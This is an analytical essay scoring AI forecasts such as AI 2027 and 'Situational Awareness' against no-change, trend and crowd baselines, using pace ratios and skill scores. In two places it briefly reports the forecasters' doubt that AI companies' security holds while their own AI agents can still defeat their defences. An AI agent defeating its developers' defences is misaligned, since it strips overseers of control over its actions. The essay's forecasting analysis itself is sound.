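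The best-known verdict on the scenario is more favourable than Spicer's. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote, "He got it all right", then added, "Okay, not literally all." He listed three exceptions. Kokotajlo had expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to first beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. The expected rise in AI-generated propaganda did not happen. Alexander was not neutral, since he had been volunteering on AI 2027 for months and was announcing it in the same post.

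Alexander and Spicer can agree on the facts and still reach different verdicts because they judged different things. Spicer counted claims, while Alexander asked whether a reader who didn't know the date could take the whole essay for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". Part of Alexander's case is an informal comparison with a no-change baseline. He points out that in 2021 hardly anyone outside research had talked to an AI system, and the best systems had trouble adding single-digit numbers. Kokotajlo's story is clearly better than one in which AI stayed at that level, which would look absurd now. This is evidence that he beat a no-change forecast, though that is the easiest baseline to beat in a fast-moving field.

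Two of Alexander's three exceptions are events that came earlier than Kokotajlo expected. This fits Spicer's impression that the scenario was, if anything, too cautious about what AI would be able to do. Spicer also thought the specific technical claims were more accurate than those about society.

Spicer's grading stops at the end of 2024. The 2025 chapter can now be graded too, and the 2026 chapter nearly can. Alexander's Diplomacy example is from the 2025 chapter, and Kokotajlo has commented on parts of the rest. Asked what he would change in those two chapters, he said he would put less emphasis on AI systems playing video games, and that one development, involving Mormons, "totally didn't happen". He was less sure about his forecast that the internet would split into hostile camps. Elon Musk had bought Twitter and Donald Trump had created Truth Social, but many people on the left were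 still using Twitter.

### AI 2027 and the pace ratio

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) is a self-assessment of the scenario's claims about 2025, published on the blog of the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI. Its main result is expressed in pace ratios rather than a hit rate. For each numerical claim, the pace ratio is an estimate of how fast the quantity changed, divided by how fast the scenario said it would change. A ratio of 1 means that the quantity changed as fast as predicted, and 0.5 means that it changed half as fast.

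OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when the scenario came out in early April 2025. The leading company in the scenario reaches $500 billion in June, roughly two and a half months later. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after about six months, so its valuation grew at a little over 0.4 times the scenario's pace. The authors' own figure is 0.44.

Their ratios differ widely:

| Quantity | Pace ratio |
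|---|---|
| Coding time horizon, against a central trajectory from the authors' 2025 model | 1.04 |
| Coding time horizon, against the trajectory they first published | 0.66 |
| Company revenue and valuation, averaged | 0.80 |
| Company valuation alone | 0.44 |
| Speed-up of AI research from AI tools | 0.17 |
| All claims, averaged by category | 0.58 to 0.66 |
| All claims, averaged one by one | 0.75 (median 0.84) |

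The authors summarise these results as about 65%. Weighting all 15 numerical predictions equally would have given a higher number, because 7 of them are about computing power, where growth was mostly on pace. The authors instead averaged by category, which gave a less flattering result, because they consider computing power less informative than measures of what AI systems can do. That seems reasonable.

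There are two figures for coding time horizons because the graph AI 2027 published of their predicted growth contained an error. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a coding task can be, in human working time, before AI systems become unreliable at it. Using the same data, progress is at 0.66 of the predicted pace when compared with the mistaken curve and 1.04 when compared with a curve that the scenario's model really did produce. A reader who relied on the published graph in April 2025 would say that the forecast was too fast.

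AI 2027's self-assessment also reports what other forecasters expected for two of the numbers it predicted. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems fix real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Respondents to a forecasting survey about AI in 2025 expected 88% by the end of the year, and the actual figure was 81%. (OpenAI has since stopped recommending the test, saying that it contains flawed problems and that models had seen solutions in training.) AI 2027 also predicted annual revenue of $18 billion for the leading company, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. The survey respondents' forecast for the leading companies' combined revenue was only about half the actual figure.

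This survey is the closest thing to a contemporary expert baseline in any of the gradings. It suggests that the scenario's authors may have predicted revenue better than other forecasters did. But the survey asked for an end-of-year test score and several companies' revenue, while the scenario gave a mid-year score and one company's revenue. A skill score requires forecasts of the same quantity, so it can't be calculated here.

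### The speed-up estimate

The lowest ratio, 0.17, is for uplift, the factor by which AI tools speed up AI research. Much of the scenario's plot depends on this factor. Second Thoughts, a newsletter that assessed AI 2027 from outside, argued that uplift was the most important number in the forecast. On this view, the 65% figure mostly reflected things like test scores and data centre construction, which are weaker evidence of what AI can do in practice.

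Kokotajlo and Lifland both replied that 0.17 was misleading. When they wrote the scenario, they believed that AI tools were already speeding up researchers' work in early 2025. METR then published a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025, and their new estimate for the end of the year was about the same as their original estimate for the start.

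Suppose, using invented numbers, that the authors thought the factor was 1.30 in April and predicted it would reach 1.50 by December. They now think it rose from 1.10 to 1.33 over that period, an increase of 0.23, which is slightly more than the 0.20 they predicted. But if they measure from their original starting point of 1.30, the increase is only 0.03 and the pace ratio is 0.15.

So the authors are right that 0.17 does not mean progress was only a sixth as fast as predicted. The low figure still reflects a mistake, because the scenario assumed AI tools were more useful than they were. As Lifland admits, the figure is also unusually uncertain. Nobody can observe uplift directly, so the authors are comparing one of their guesses with another. In an Anthropic survey they cite, technical staff reported a median coding speed-up of 2x, while METR's trial had found a slowdown. Second Thoughts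 accepted the clarification and corrected the post. Its assessment reinterpreted the authors' own ratios and did not score a baseline.

### The August 2026 update

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project regraded the scenario and put the pace at 70% to 90%, depending on which numbers it included and how it combined them. It uses 75% as a single figure. Part of the rise since February is real, because revenue had moved further ahead of the story. Lifland had also said earlier in the year that valuations were about on trend, close to the $1 trillion that the story gives for April 2026. A reader objected that OpenAI's official valuation was still $852 billion and that only trading in private shares had passed $1 trillion. Valuations jump when a company raises money, so the valuation ratio can change a great deal in a few months.

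The authors had also changed the list of claims. They dropped the mid-2025 test scores, including the SWE-bench prediction that had gone badly, and the late-2025 computing predictions, which had mostly gone well. They also split the uplift estimate into separate estimates for public AI systems and those companies use internally. Leaving out expired predictions makes sense for judging the current pace, but as a result the 65% and the 75% don't measure the same quantity.

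Their largest error in the new list is on public salience, or how much AI is on people's minds. The survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase. They reported the failure but wonder whether they should have picked a better measure, since AI seems to them far more prominent than a year before. They may well be right, but a grader who replaces a measure after seeing the result can make almost any forecast look accurate.

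### The qualitative claims

In February the authors also judged most of the scenario's text to be on pace. In the story's mid-2025, companies advertise AI agents that can order a burrito, but have trouble attracting users to them. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with an animation of it booking a trip, and had trouble attracting users too. The scenario was clearly wrong about the gap between companies. Its leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the authors now estimate the real lead at zero to two months.

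Some of these claims were easy to get right. The authors acknowledge this about a long passage on how companies train models to follow a written list of rules, because companies were already doing this when the scenario came out. The passage on agents mentions Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, as already on the market. A no-change forecast made in April 2025 would have included computer-using agents with few users.

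Readers found further problems, several of them in the comments on the AI Futures Project post:

- In the story, the leading company uses its best model internally for months before the public gets anything comparable. One reader pointed out that the real delay now seemed to be about a month. An author agreed and said that he had forgotten to mention it.
- The authors counted the story's warnings about bioweapons as on track because Anthropic had moved to a stricter safety level. Another reader objected that Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for that level.
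- A third reader noted that, going by the authors' own graph, no existing system could yet handle tasks as long as the story's "Agent-1" could. He asked how the claims about Agent-1 could then be mostly correct.

Forgetting the miss was probably an honest mistake, and the authors publicly conceded it at once. But people who grade their own work are more likely to forget a miss than a hit, which is a good reason to use an outside grader.

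By August the authors thought that their chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had been very accurate, but that their chapter on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", had not. In the second chapter, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a high priority, and the authors saw no sign of that. The story was about right in putting China six months behind, as one analysis estimated about seven. It was too optimistic about security. Its leading company can protect itself against insiders and skilled criminal groups, but the authors doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI could claim as much while their own AI agents could still defeat their defences.

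Neither the February nor the August grading tested the qualitative claims against a baseline.

### Why a pace ratio below 1 shows neither skill nor its absence

A pace ratio compares reality only with the scenario, not with a baseline. A pace of 65% is therefore not a mark of 65 out of 100, and being below 1 does not in itself make it a failure.

Suppose the authors of a scenario say that some quantity will rise by 100 units, and it really rises by 65. The pace ratio is 0.65 and the scenario's error is 35. Whether that is good depends on what the baseline forecast was:

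| Rise that the baseline forecast | Baseline's error | Scenario's error | Scenario's skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no change) | 65 | 35 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 45 | 35 | 0.22 |
| 30 | 35 | 35 | 0 |
| 50 | 15 | 35 | −1.33 |

The same ratio can go with a good or a terrible skill score, depending on the baseline. The scenario is more accurate than a no-change forecast whenever the ratio is above 0.5, but whether it is more accurate than a trend line depends on how steep the line was. If past growth pointed to a rise of 50, extending the trend line would have given a much better forecast than the scenario did. Even a ratio of exactly 1 would show no skill if the trend line had given the same answer.

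The AI 2027 aggregate of 65% doesn't show how much its forecasts varied in skill against a no-change baseline. On SWE-bench, AI 2027 missed by 10.5 points, while a forecast of no change from 72% would have missed by 2.5, which gives a skill score of 1 − 10.5 ÷ 2.5 = −3.2. On revenue, AI 2027 missed by about $2 billion. OpenAI's revenue was still only about $10 billion a year in June 2025, so a no-change forecast made in April would have missed by at least $10 billion, which gives AI 2027 a skill score of at least 0.8.

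Another reason not to count a ratio below 1 against the authors is that they expected one. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that readers should treat AI 2027 as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning the team thought there was about a four in five chance that things would go more slowly. Kokotajlo's median date for the explosive phase had moved from 2027 to 2028 by the time the scenario came out. He kept 2027, which was still his most likely year, partly because changing it would have been a lot of work. The most likely year can come before the median when the later possibilities are spread over many years.

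The authors use the ratio to adjust their next forecast, after writing a detailed trajectory and measuring how fast reality is moving along it. In February, they used a pace of 65% to move the story's year of explosive progress from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. They then pushed it back a little further because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow. This is a sensible way to update a forecast if reality is following roughly the same path, but it isn't meant to test whether the authors forecast better than someone else would have.

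### "Situational Awareness"

The third widely graded work is "Situational Awareness", a 165-page essay published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI. In it he argues that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Much of the argument is explicit extrapolation. He expected the computation used to train leading models to grow about threefold a year, improvements in algorithms to contribute about as much, and the revenue of leading AI products to double every six months.

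The most careful check, an outside audit of public data up to June 2025, found that investment, chip production and electricity use were close to his projections. Algorithmic progress was also roughly in line with them, though with wide uncertainty. The largest single training clusters had about 100,000 to 150,000 chips, compared with the around 300,000 his trend implied, and revenue was several months behind. Two later scorecards, from March and June 2026, also found the technical trends mostly on track, but a language model did most of the research and drafting for both. His clearest miss was revenue according to the March scorecard, but according to the June one it was his forecast that freely downloadable models would fall behind.

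Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checks each prediction in Aschenbrenner's essay against evidence up to May 2026. By his count, eight predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true and eight about political economy had proved false. Dubach concludes that a vivid story with specific dates works well as a forecast where progress follows regular patterns, as with computing power and investment, and badly where outcomes depend on elections and political coalitions.

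Spicer had a similar impression of Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, and the China chapter of AI 2027 also fits the pattern. This could mean that these writers understand technology better than politics, but technology and investment are also the subjects where a trend line does best. None of the graders of "Situational Awareness" scored a trend line for comparison. Aschenbrenner wrote that his forecast "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph", and Lifland told AXRP that "a lot of" the forecast behind AI 2027's dates "was just a simple extrapolation". A trend baseline would have scored nearly the same on claims of that kind.

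## What experts, forecasters and sceptics expected in the same years

The gradings include little about what other people expected when the scenarios came out, but several forecasts from the same years survive. In August 2021, the month Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", paid forecasters estimated how well AI systems would do on two difficult tests. AI researchers had been answering survey questions about similar abilities since 2016. Before AI 2027 came out, 421 people answered a survey about AI in 2025. A few sceptics have also predicted in writing that much less will happen than the enthusiasts expect.

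### The Hypermind forecasts of August 2021

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The forecasters estimated the best score any AI system would reach on each of four tests by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two of the tests, MATH and MMLU, are relevant to Kokotajlo's scenario. MATH contains competition problems with free-form answers, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level.

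The table compares the forecasters with a no-change forecast, which keeps each score at its August 2021 level. The 2023 MATH result comes from *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023). For June 2025, the table uses the 94.8% that AI systems had reached by January, according to *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus.

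| Test and date | August 2021 | Forecast | Outcome | Forecasters' error | No-change error | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 | 43.4 | 0.13 |
| MATH, June 2023 | 6.9% | 21% | 69.6% | 48.6 | 62.7 | 0.22 |
| MATH, June 2025 | 6.9% | 52% | At least 94.8% | At least 42.8 | At least 87.9 | About 0.5 |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 44% | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 | 23.5 | 0.56 |

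The forecasters beat the no-change forecast in every row but still badly underestimated progress. Both results for 2022 fell outside their 90% ranges. They did better on the other two tests, with video recognition slightly above their forecast (75.3% against 73.0%) and resistance to images altered to fool the system slightly below it (66.6% against 70.4%).

The result in the first row depends on a single day. Google published Minerva, the model that raised the best MATH score from about 7% to 50.3%, on the day the question closed. If Google had published it a day later, the no-change forecast would have been almost exactly right and the forecasters would have been about six points too high. The later rows don't have this problem.

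Low effort and the limits of Hypermind's interface may explain some of the poor forecasts, but probably not all. The prize money averaged about $20 per person per question, and the interface limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, about $2,500 for a forecast of the 2026 MATH score with no such limit. They gave about a 75% chance that the score would be below 50.3%, the level AI had already reached in 2022. Lifland also took part in the Hypermind contest. The actual MATH score was far out in the tail of his forecast, which he later called "quite poor".

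Steinhardt was surprised in 2021 that the forecasters expected as much as 52% by 2025. He suspected that the typical machine learning researcher would have been even further off, but no researchers had registered forecasts that he could check.

Forecasters had little warning that they were about to underestimate AI progress so badly. A July 2021 review of 64 resolved Metaculus questions about AI, cited in an Open Philanthropy analysis, found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had instead tended to expect faster progress than occurred.

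### What AI researchers expected

Nobody surveyed AI researchers in 2021, and the closest surveys are from 2016, 2019 and 2022. The most useful here is AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, because it asked about 32 narrow tasks, many of which AI systems have since managed. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it within a year. Half the respondents gave the number of years until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

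Levermore (2023) went through the list in February 2023 and judged which tasks AI systems had publicly achieved. Some of the 32:

| Task | Median year for a 50% chance | Median chance by 2026 (other half of respondents) | Achieved by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 70% | Yes |
| Answer easily googled factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 50% | Yes |
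| Write simple, readable Python code | 2026 | 50% | Yes |
| Answer factual questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 40% | Yes |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players, seeing only the screen | 2021 | 70% | No |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2021–22 | 55% | No |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2023 | 25% | No |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university maths contest | 2051 | 5% | No |

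Levermore's verdicts are debatable. ChatGPT had been out for less than three months when he marked the essay task as not achieved, and another grader might well have marked it as achieved. He counted 10 of the 32 tasks as achieved, but his 90% range for the true number was 7 to 15.

The researchers predicted the overall pace well. Levermore estimates that they expected about 9 tasks to be feasible by then, and their Brier score was 0.21. A no-change forecast that no task would become feasible would have scored 0.31, which gives the researchers a skill score of about 0.3 against it. When Levermore recalculated their Brier score as if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, it worsened to 0.27, and it would have worsened to 0.29 if they had expected every task 1.5 times sooner.

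The researchers were less good at predicting which tasks would come first. AI systems had achieved four of the eight tasks that they had given at least a 50% chance by then, and six of the other 24. Giving every task a 31% chance would have earned the same score of 0.21. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the researchers, since nobody knew in 2016 that 31% of the tasks would be achieved, and Levermore's method rounds their probabilities down. But their errors followed a pattern, with AI progressing faster than they expected at text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics. Kokotajlo made a similar mistake in 2021 when he gave AI systems that play video games a large part in his later chapters.

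The researchers' worst forecasts may prove to be those about mathematics. Their median forecast for when AI would match the best Putnam entrants was 2051, but AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The Olympiad is for school students, so that result doesn't settle the question, but 2051 now looks far too late.

Survey dates for AI that outperforms people at everything depend heavily on when and how the question is asked. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023, asking when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, compared with 2060 in a similar survey a year earlier. The date had moved by only one year in the six years before the earlier survey.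 *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) also reports 2060 for a similar question, from a survey in late 2019.

The wording of a survey question matters about as much as the year. In 2023, respondents who named a year for a 50% chance gave dates averaging 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years reached 50% only after 34 years. When Grace and colleagues asked about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, the combined date was 2116. A scenario writer who predicted superhuman AI for the 2040s would therefore look fairly ordinary or extremely bold, depending on which question a grader used for comparison.

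A grader could compare one figure from the 2023 survey with the central claim of AI 2027. The surveyed researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2027. The AI 2027 team thought there was about a one in five chance that events would move at least as fast as their story. The two questions aren't the same, but the gap between the AI 2027 team and the wider field is smaller than the story alone would suggest.

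### Which claims in the 2021 scenario have a counterpart

Kokotajlo's essay gives no score for MATH or MMLU, and the researchers' tasks overlap with its claims only in places. The closest matches are loose:

| Claim in "What 2026 Looks Like" | Closest forecast by others |
|---|---|
| The largest training run by 2024 uses about 5 × 10²⁵ operations | Two Hypermind questions about how much computing power countries and organisations use |
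| Chatbots spread and become more capable | MATH and MMLU scores, and the survey tasks on essays and answering questions |
| AI first beats humans at Diplomacy in 2025 | Survey dates for StarCraft, Go and poker |
| The United States restricts chip exports to China in mid-2024 | A 2018 prediction about chips and the US–China trade war |
| Hype begins to fade in 2024, AI propaganda grows, the internet splits into camps | None of these |

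The 2018 State of AI Report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war within a year. Its team marked that prediction as a miss in 2019. Chips were at the centre of American export controls by 2022, later than the team had predicted but before 2024, when Kokotajlo expected the restrictions. The team also foresaw the conflict, so Kokotajlo was not alone in expecting it.

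None of these matches allows a skill score for any single claim, but they do show that most forecasters in August 2021 did not share Kokotajlo's general picture of fast-improving language models. People with money at stake that month expected MATH scores to rise slowly, but they rose sharply. We don't know whether Kokotajlo would have done better on that question, and Spicer had the impression that Kokotajlo, too, had been overcautious about what AI would be able to do.

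### Unusual judgement or early attention

In 2025 Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk on the forum LessWrong, went back to Kokotajlo's 2021 essay to decide how much weight to give AI 2027. He found the essay surprisingly prescient about the failures of language models as well as their successes. In Ruthenis's view, Kokotajlo had correctly predicted the argument over whether the models really understand anything, the rise of reasoning models, and the money put into apps that didn't quite work. He had also predicted a relative lull in 2024, the models' continuing trouble acting independently and having new ideas, and public indifference to alarming demonstrations. Kokotajlo wrote the essay before ChatGPT existed, and Ruthenis said he could not have come close to it himself. But AI 2027 seemed "very… ordinary" to him, much like what well-informed people already expected.

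Ruthenis then wondered whether the difference was in himself, since he had barely known how deep learning worked in 2021. Someone immersed in the field that year might have found the older essay just as ordinary. He asked Kokotajlo how speculative the essay had felt to write. He also asked whether Kokotajlo's advantage had come from unusually good prediction, or from paying attention to the right things when nobody else was and then doing fairly basic extrapolation. Ruthenis thought this affected how far AI 2027 should be expected to beat other forecasts, since many more people were now watching the same things.

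Kokotajlo remembered that his predictions had seemed less wild to insiders than to everyone else. People he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic had told him "Great post, super helpful, seems about right to me." He attributed about two-thirds of the contrast Ruthenis felt between the 2021 essay and AI 2027 to how much Ruthenis had learned since 2021. He attributed the rest to AI 2027 being more cautious, since it had several authors, more reviewers and limited space, and they had cut many subplots. But he considered AI 2027 more speculative in one important way. The 2021 essay followed fairly ordinary growth in AI and its effects on society, whereas AI 2027 does that for about two years and then tries to describe an explosion in AI progress. He wrote that it would be a huge achievement if AI 2027 looked as accurate in 2029 as the 2021 essay did at the time he was writing.

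When asked about his advantage, he said the best way he knows to make unusually good predictions is to pay attention to the right things early and then extrapolate simply.

This seems right about how people come to forecast well, and deciding what to watch takes judgement. But it also means that an ordinary trend forecast by someone watching the same trends might have scored about as well as the essay. The advantage Kokotajlo describes also lasts only while others aren't watching those trends. The success of his 2021 essay is therefore weaker evidence for AI 2027 than it would be if he had seen something other close observers of AI had missed.

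His recollection about the insiders is informative but shouldn't carry much weight. He was recalling friendly remarks about four years later, and people who disagreed may have said nothing. Agreeing with a finished story is also easier than producing the same forecast unprompted. Steinhardt's experience suggests that informal impressions of experts' views can mislead. He had concluded from hallway conversations that AI experts were underestimating progress even more than professional forecasters were, but when some experts wrote down formal forecasts in 2022, they did better than the generalist forecasters.

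### Compared with whom

A crowd of forecasters can be a hard baseline or an easy one. In July 2022 the best MMLU score was 67.5%, and two crowds were forecasting what it would be in June 2023. Hypermind's median was 72.5%, and Metaculus's was about 83%, according to a reader's comment on *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*. The outcome was 86.4%, set by GPT-4. Suppose a scenario writer had said 80% that July and so missed by 6.4 points:

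| Baseline | Its forecast | Its error | Writer's skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 67.5% | 18.9 | 0.66 |
| Hypermind | 72.5% | 13.9 | 0.54 |
| Metaculus | 83% | 3.4 | −0.88 |

The writer looks skilful compared with one crowd and poor compared with another, although both crowds were forecasting the same number in the same summer. People inside the AI companies would have been even harder to beat. One man who forecast on Hypermind and in a 2022 forecasting tournament left out an MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

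Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that it helps to include a comparison group whose abilities readers already roughly know, such as the general public or CIA analysts. How much skill Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario shows depends on the group. Compared with the public, most of whom had never talked to an AI system, he almost certainly shows skill. He probably shows some compared with the typical AI researcher, if Steinhardt is right about what researchers would have said. Compared with his acquaintances at OpenAI and Anthropic, he may show very little. A reader deciding whether to trust him over other insiders needs that last comparison, the one for which nobody recorded any numbers.

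### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The evidence for 2025 is much better. AI Digest, a website that explains AI to general readers, opened a survey in late 2024 with questions about the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

Five questions were about AI tests: machine learning research problems (RE-Bench), software repairs (SWE-bench Verified), hacking competitions (Cybench), simple computer tasks (OSWorld) and very hard mathematics (FrontierMath). While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised some of the starting scores. The second figure in brackets allows for this.

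| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Median's error | No-change error | Skill score of median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.53 (0.52) | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 | 25.9 (9.2) | 0.73 (0.23) |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 | 47 | 0.57 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 | 48.1 | 0.74 |
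| FrontierMath | 2.0% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 | 38.7 (16.7) | 0.98 (0.96) |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | $14.4bn | $25.7bn | 0.44 |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.38–0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 1.375 | 0.175–0.245 | −6.9 to −4.6 |

The median respondent beat the no-change forecast on every test and on revenue, but did much worse than it on public concern. AI 2027's largest error in August 2026 was also about how much the public was thinking about AI.

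Some of the successes were partly luck. On FrontierMath, the median forecast made before o3 was about 30% below the outcome, and the median made afterwards was about 10% above it. Combining the two groups produced the nearly perfect forecast of 40%. OSWorld's maintainers also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so scores from before and after the change are hard to compare.

The revenue forecast failed because revenue grew about 4.8 times, faster than anyone's trend line. Many respondents extrapolated growth of two to three times a year. The starting figure they saw was also out of date, but even tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, far below the outcome. Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer, and only 58% of the ranges for revenue did.

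Survey respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating in each of four areas, one of which OpenAI later dropped. For the other three, the median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings, which gives the median forecasts a Brier score of 0.26. Answering 50% each time would have scored 0.25, and forecasting no change would have scored 1, the worst possible.

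The AI Futures Project cited this survey when it graded AI 2027. The two sets of forecasts don't match well enough in dates and quantities to calculate a skill score, but rough comparisons are possible. AI 2027's revenue forecast for one company was higher than the median respondent's for all three together, and so closer to the truth. On SWE-bench Verified, a straight line from the respondents' later starting score to their year-end median passes through about 80% in mid-2025. That is too high, but by only about half as much as AI 2027's forecast. AI 2027 was written some months after the survey opened, which should have given it an advantage on both.

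AI 2027 has an OSWorld prediction for August 2025. *Checking in on AI-2027* argues that it came true in September, only weeks late, though the first measurement used a revised version of the test. The survey doesn't cover the theft of model weights, Chinese industrial policy or how much AI speeds up AI research, which leaves much of AI 2027's plot without a baseline.

AI Digest found most of the respondents through X and its newsletter, and they weren't typical of AI researchers, let alone the public. Half expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2030, while the researchers in the 2023 survey gave 2047. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. The respondents share much of the outlook behind AI 2027, which makes them a demanding baseline for it, and a scenario that only matched them could still be well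 ahead of the wider field. That outlook gave no visible advantage within the group, as respondents who expected those machines by 2030 did slightly worse on the tests than the rest, though the difference was well within what chance could produce.

### The sceptics

Sceptics of fast AI progress have written dated forecasts that come close to predicting no change. The State of AI Report dismisses such forecasts. Most of its own predictions are about unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition, so it says that predicting nothing unusual "would score well and say nothing". But predicting no change doesn't score well when the forecasts are numbers. In the AI Digest survey, someone who did so for 2025 would have scored terribly on everything except public concern.

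Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who used to run MIT's AI laboratory, has kept the best-known sceptical record. In January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and he grades them every New Year's Day. In many of them he predicts that something will happen no earlier than a certain year. Such a prediction fails only if the event comes early, and counts as correct even if it never happens. A scenario writer's claims, by contrast, usually fail when progress is slow. Brooks's hit rate and Kokotajlo's would therefore not be directly comparable, even if the same person had graded both.

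Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, predicted that by the end of 2025 no single AI system would solve more than four tasks from a list he had helped write. He and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, had drawn up the list for a bet about 2027. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* marks the prediction correct and says that AI could perhaps pass one of the tasks, on reading comprehension. Marcus also predicted that humanoid household robots would be "all demo and very little product" in 2026, which still has some months left.

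Marcus made the only fully correct prediction of the twelve about 2025 that Taylor graded. Ten were wrong or mostly wrong, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human. A forecaster who predicted no change would have done very well on these twelve, but they are a convenience sample, and Taylor points out that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect a lot from AI. Taylor's own sceptical guess, that language models would still fail at certain easy word puzzles, was among the wrong ones. Marcus's correct prediction also shows no special skill if most AI researchers would have expected AI to fail most of the tasks on his list.

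The most direct reply to AI 2027 is *My AI Predictions for 2027*, by the programmer Taylor Gordon Lunt (2025). Lunt forecasts that "nothing particularly scary happens" by the end of 2027, beyond the hype-driven scares already common in 2025. He predicts that AI won't be meaningfully improving itself, outperforming most programmers or running companies. He also expects that Chinese spies won't steal model weights and that the president won't seriously discuss nationalising AI. Lunt argues that language models are good at recall and step-by-step logic but bad at making new connections, and that bigger models won't fix this. He also objects that AI 2027's estimates of how fast AI would improve itself rest on guesses, however much mathematics follows. He says his own forecast is guesswork too.

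His forecast does include some change. He expects the market for AI companions to at least double, AI systems to stay on task for much longer without supervision, and informed people to broadly acknowledge that language models have reached a plateau. A few of his claims would be hard for anyone else to grade, such as that AI makes him less than 25% more productive.

Lunt's forecast has more than a year left to run, so it can't be given a final grade yet, but parts of it already look shaky. The AI Futures Project's August regrading shows little sign of the plateau Lunt predicted. It also raises doubts about whether the leading companies' defences can withstand their own AI agents, which are hard to reconcile with Lunt's prediction that nothing scary would happen. Lunt is doing better than the scenario on China so far, as there is no sign of the merger of AI projects that the scenario describes.

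Lunt and AI 2027 flatly disagree mainly about events in 2027, including the theft of the weights and the automation of AI research. In early 2028, a grader will be able to score both lists of claims by the same rules, which nobody could do for the 2021 scenario. If those events don't happen, Lunt will be right about most of the disputed claims. The AI 2027 team would have expected that result, since they thought their story was probably too fast.

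## When forecasters were scored against simple algorithms

In several fields, the typical expert usually failed to beat simple algorithms at answering the same questions. The algorithms predicted only that things would stay as they were or keep changing at the same rate.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In June 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute opened a four-month forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. Some of the 169 participants were experts in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The others were superforecasters, generalists with a strong record in earlier forecasting contests. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group persuaded the other much, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. The experts remained more worried than the superforecasters, especially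 about AI.

Of the 172 questions, 38 had an answer by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a summary of the results so far, compares the participants with two algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extrapolated the current trend. The summary doesn't give the trend algorithm's exact rule.

The typical participant did not beat either algorithm, though a few of the 169 may well have beaten both. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts on each question raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the distance from the middle of a group to its top sixth. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat the trend algorithm.

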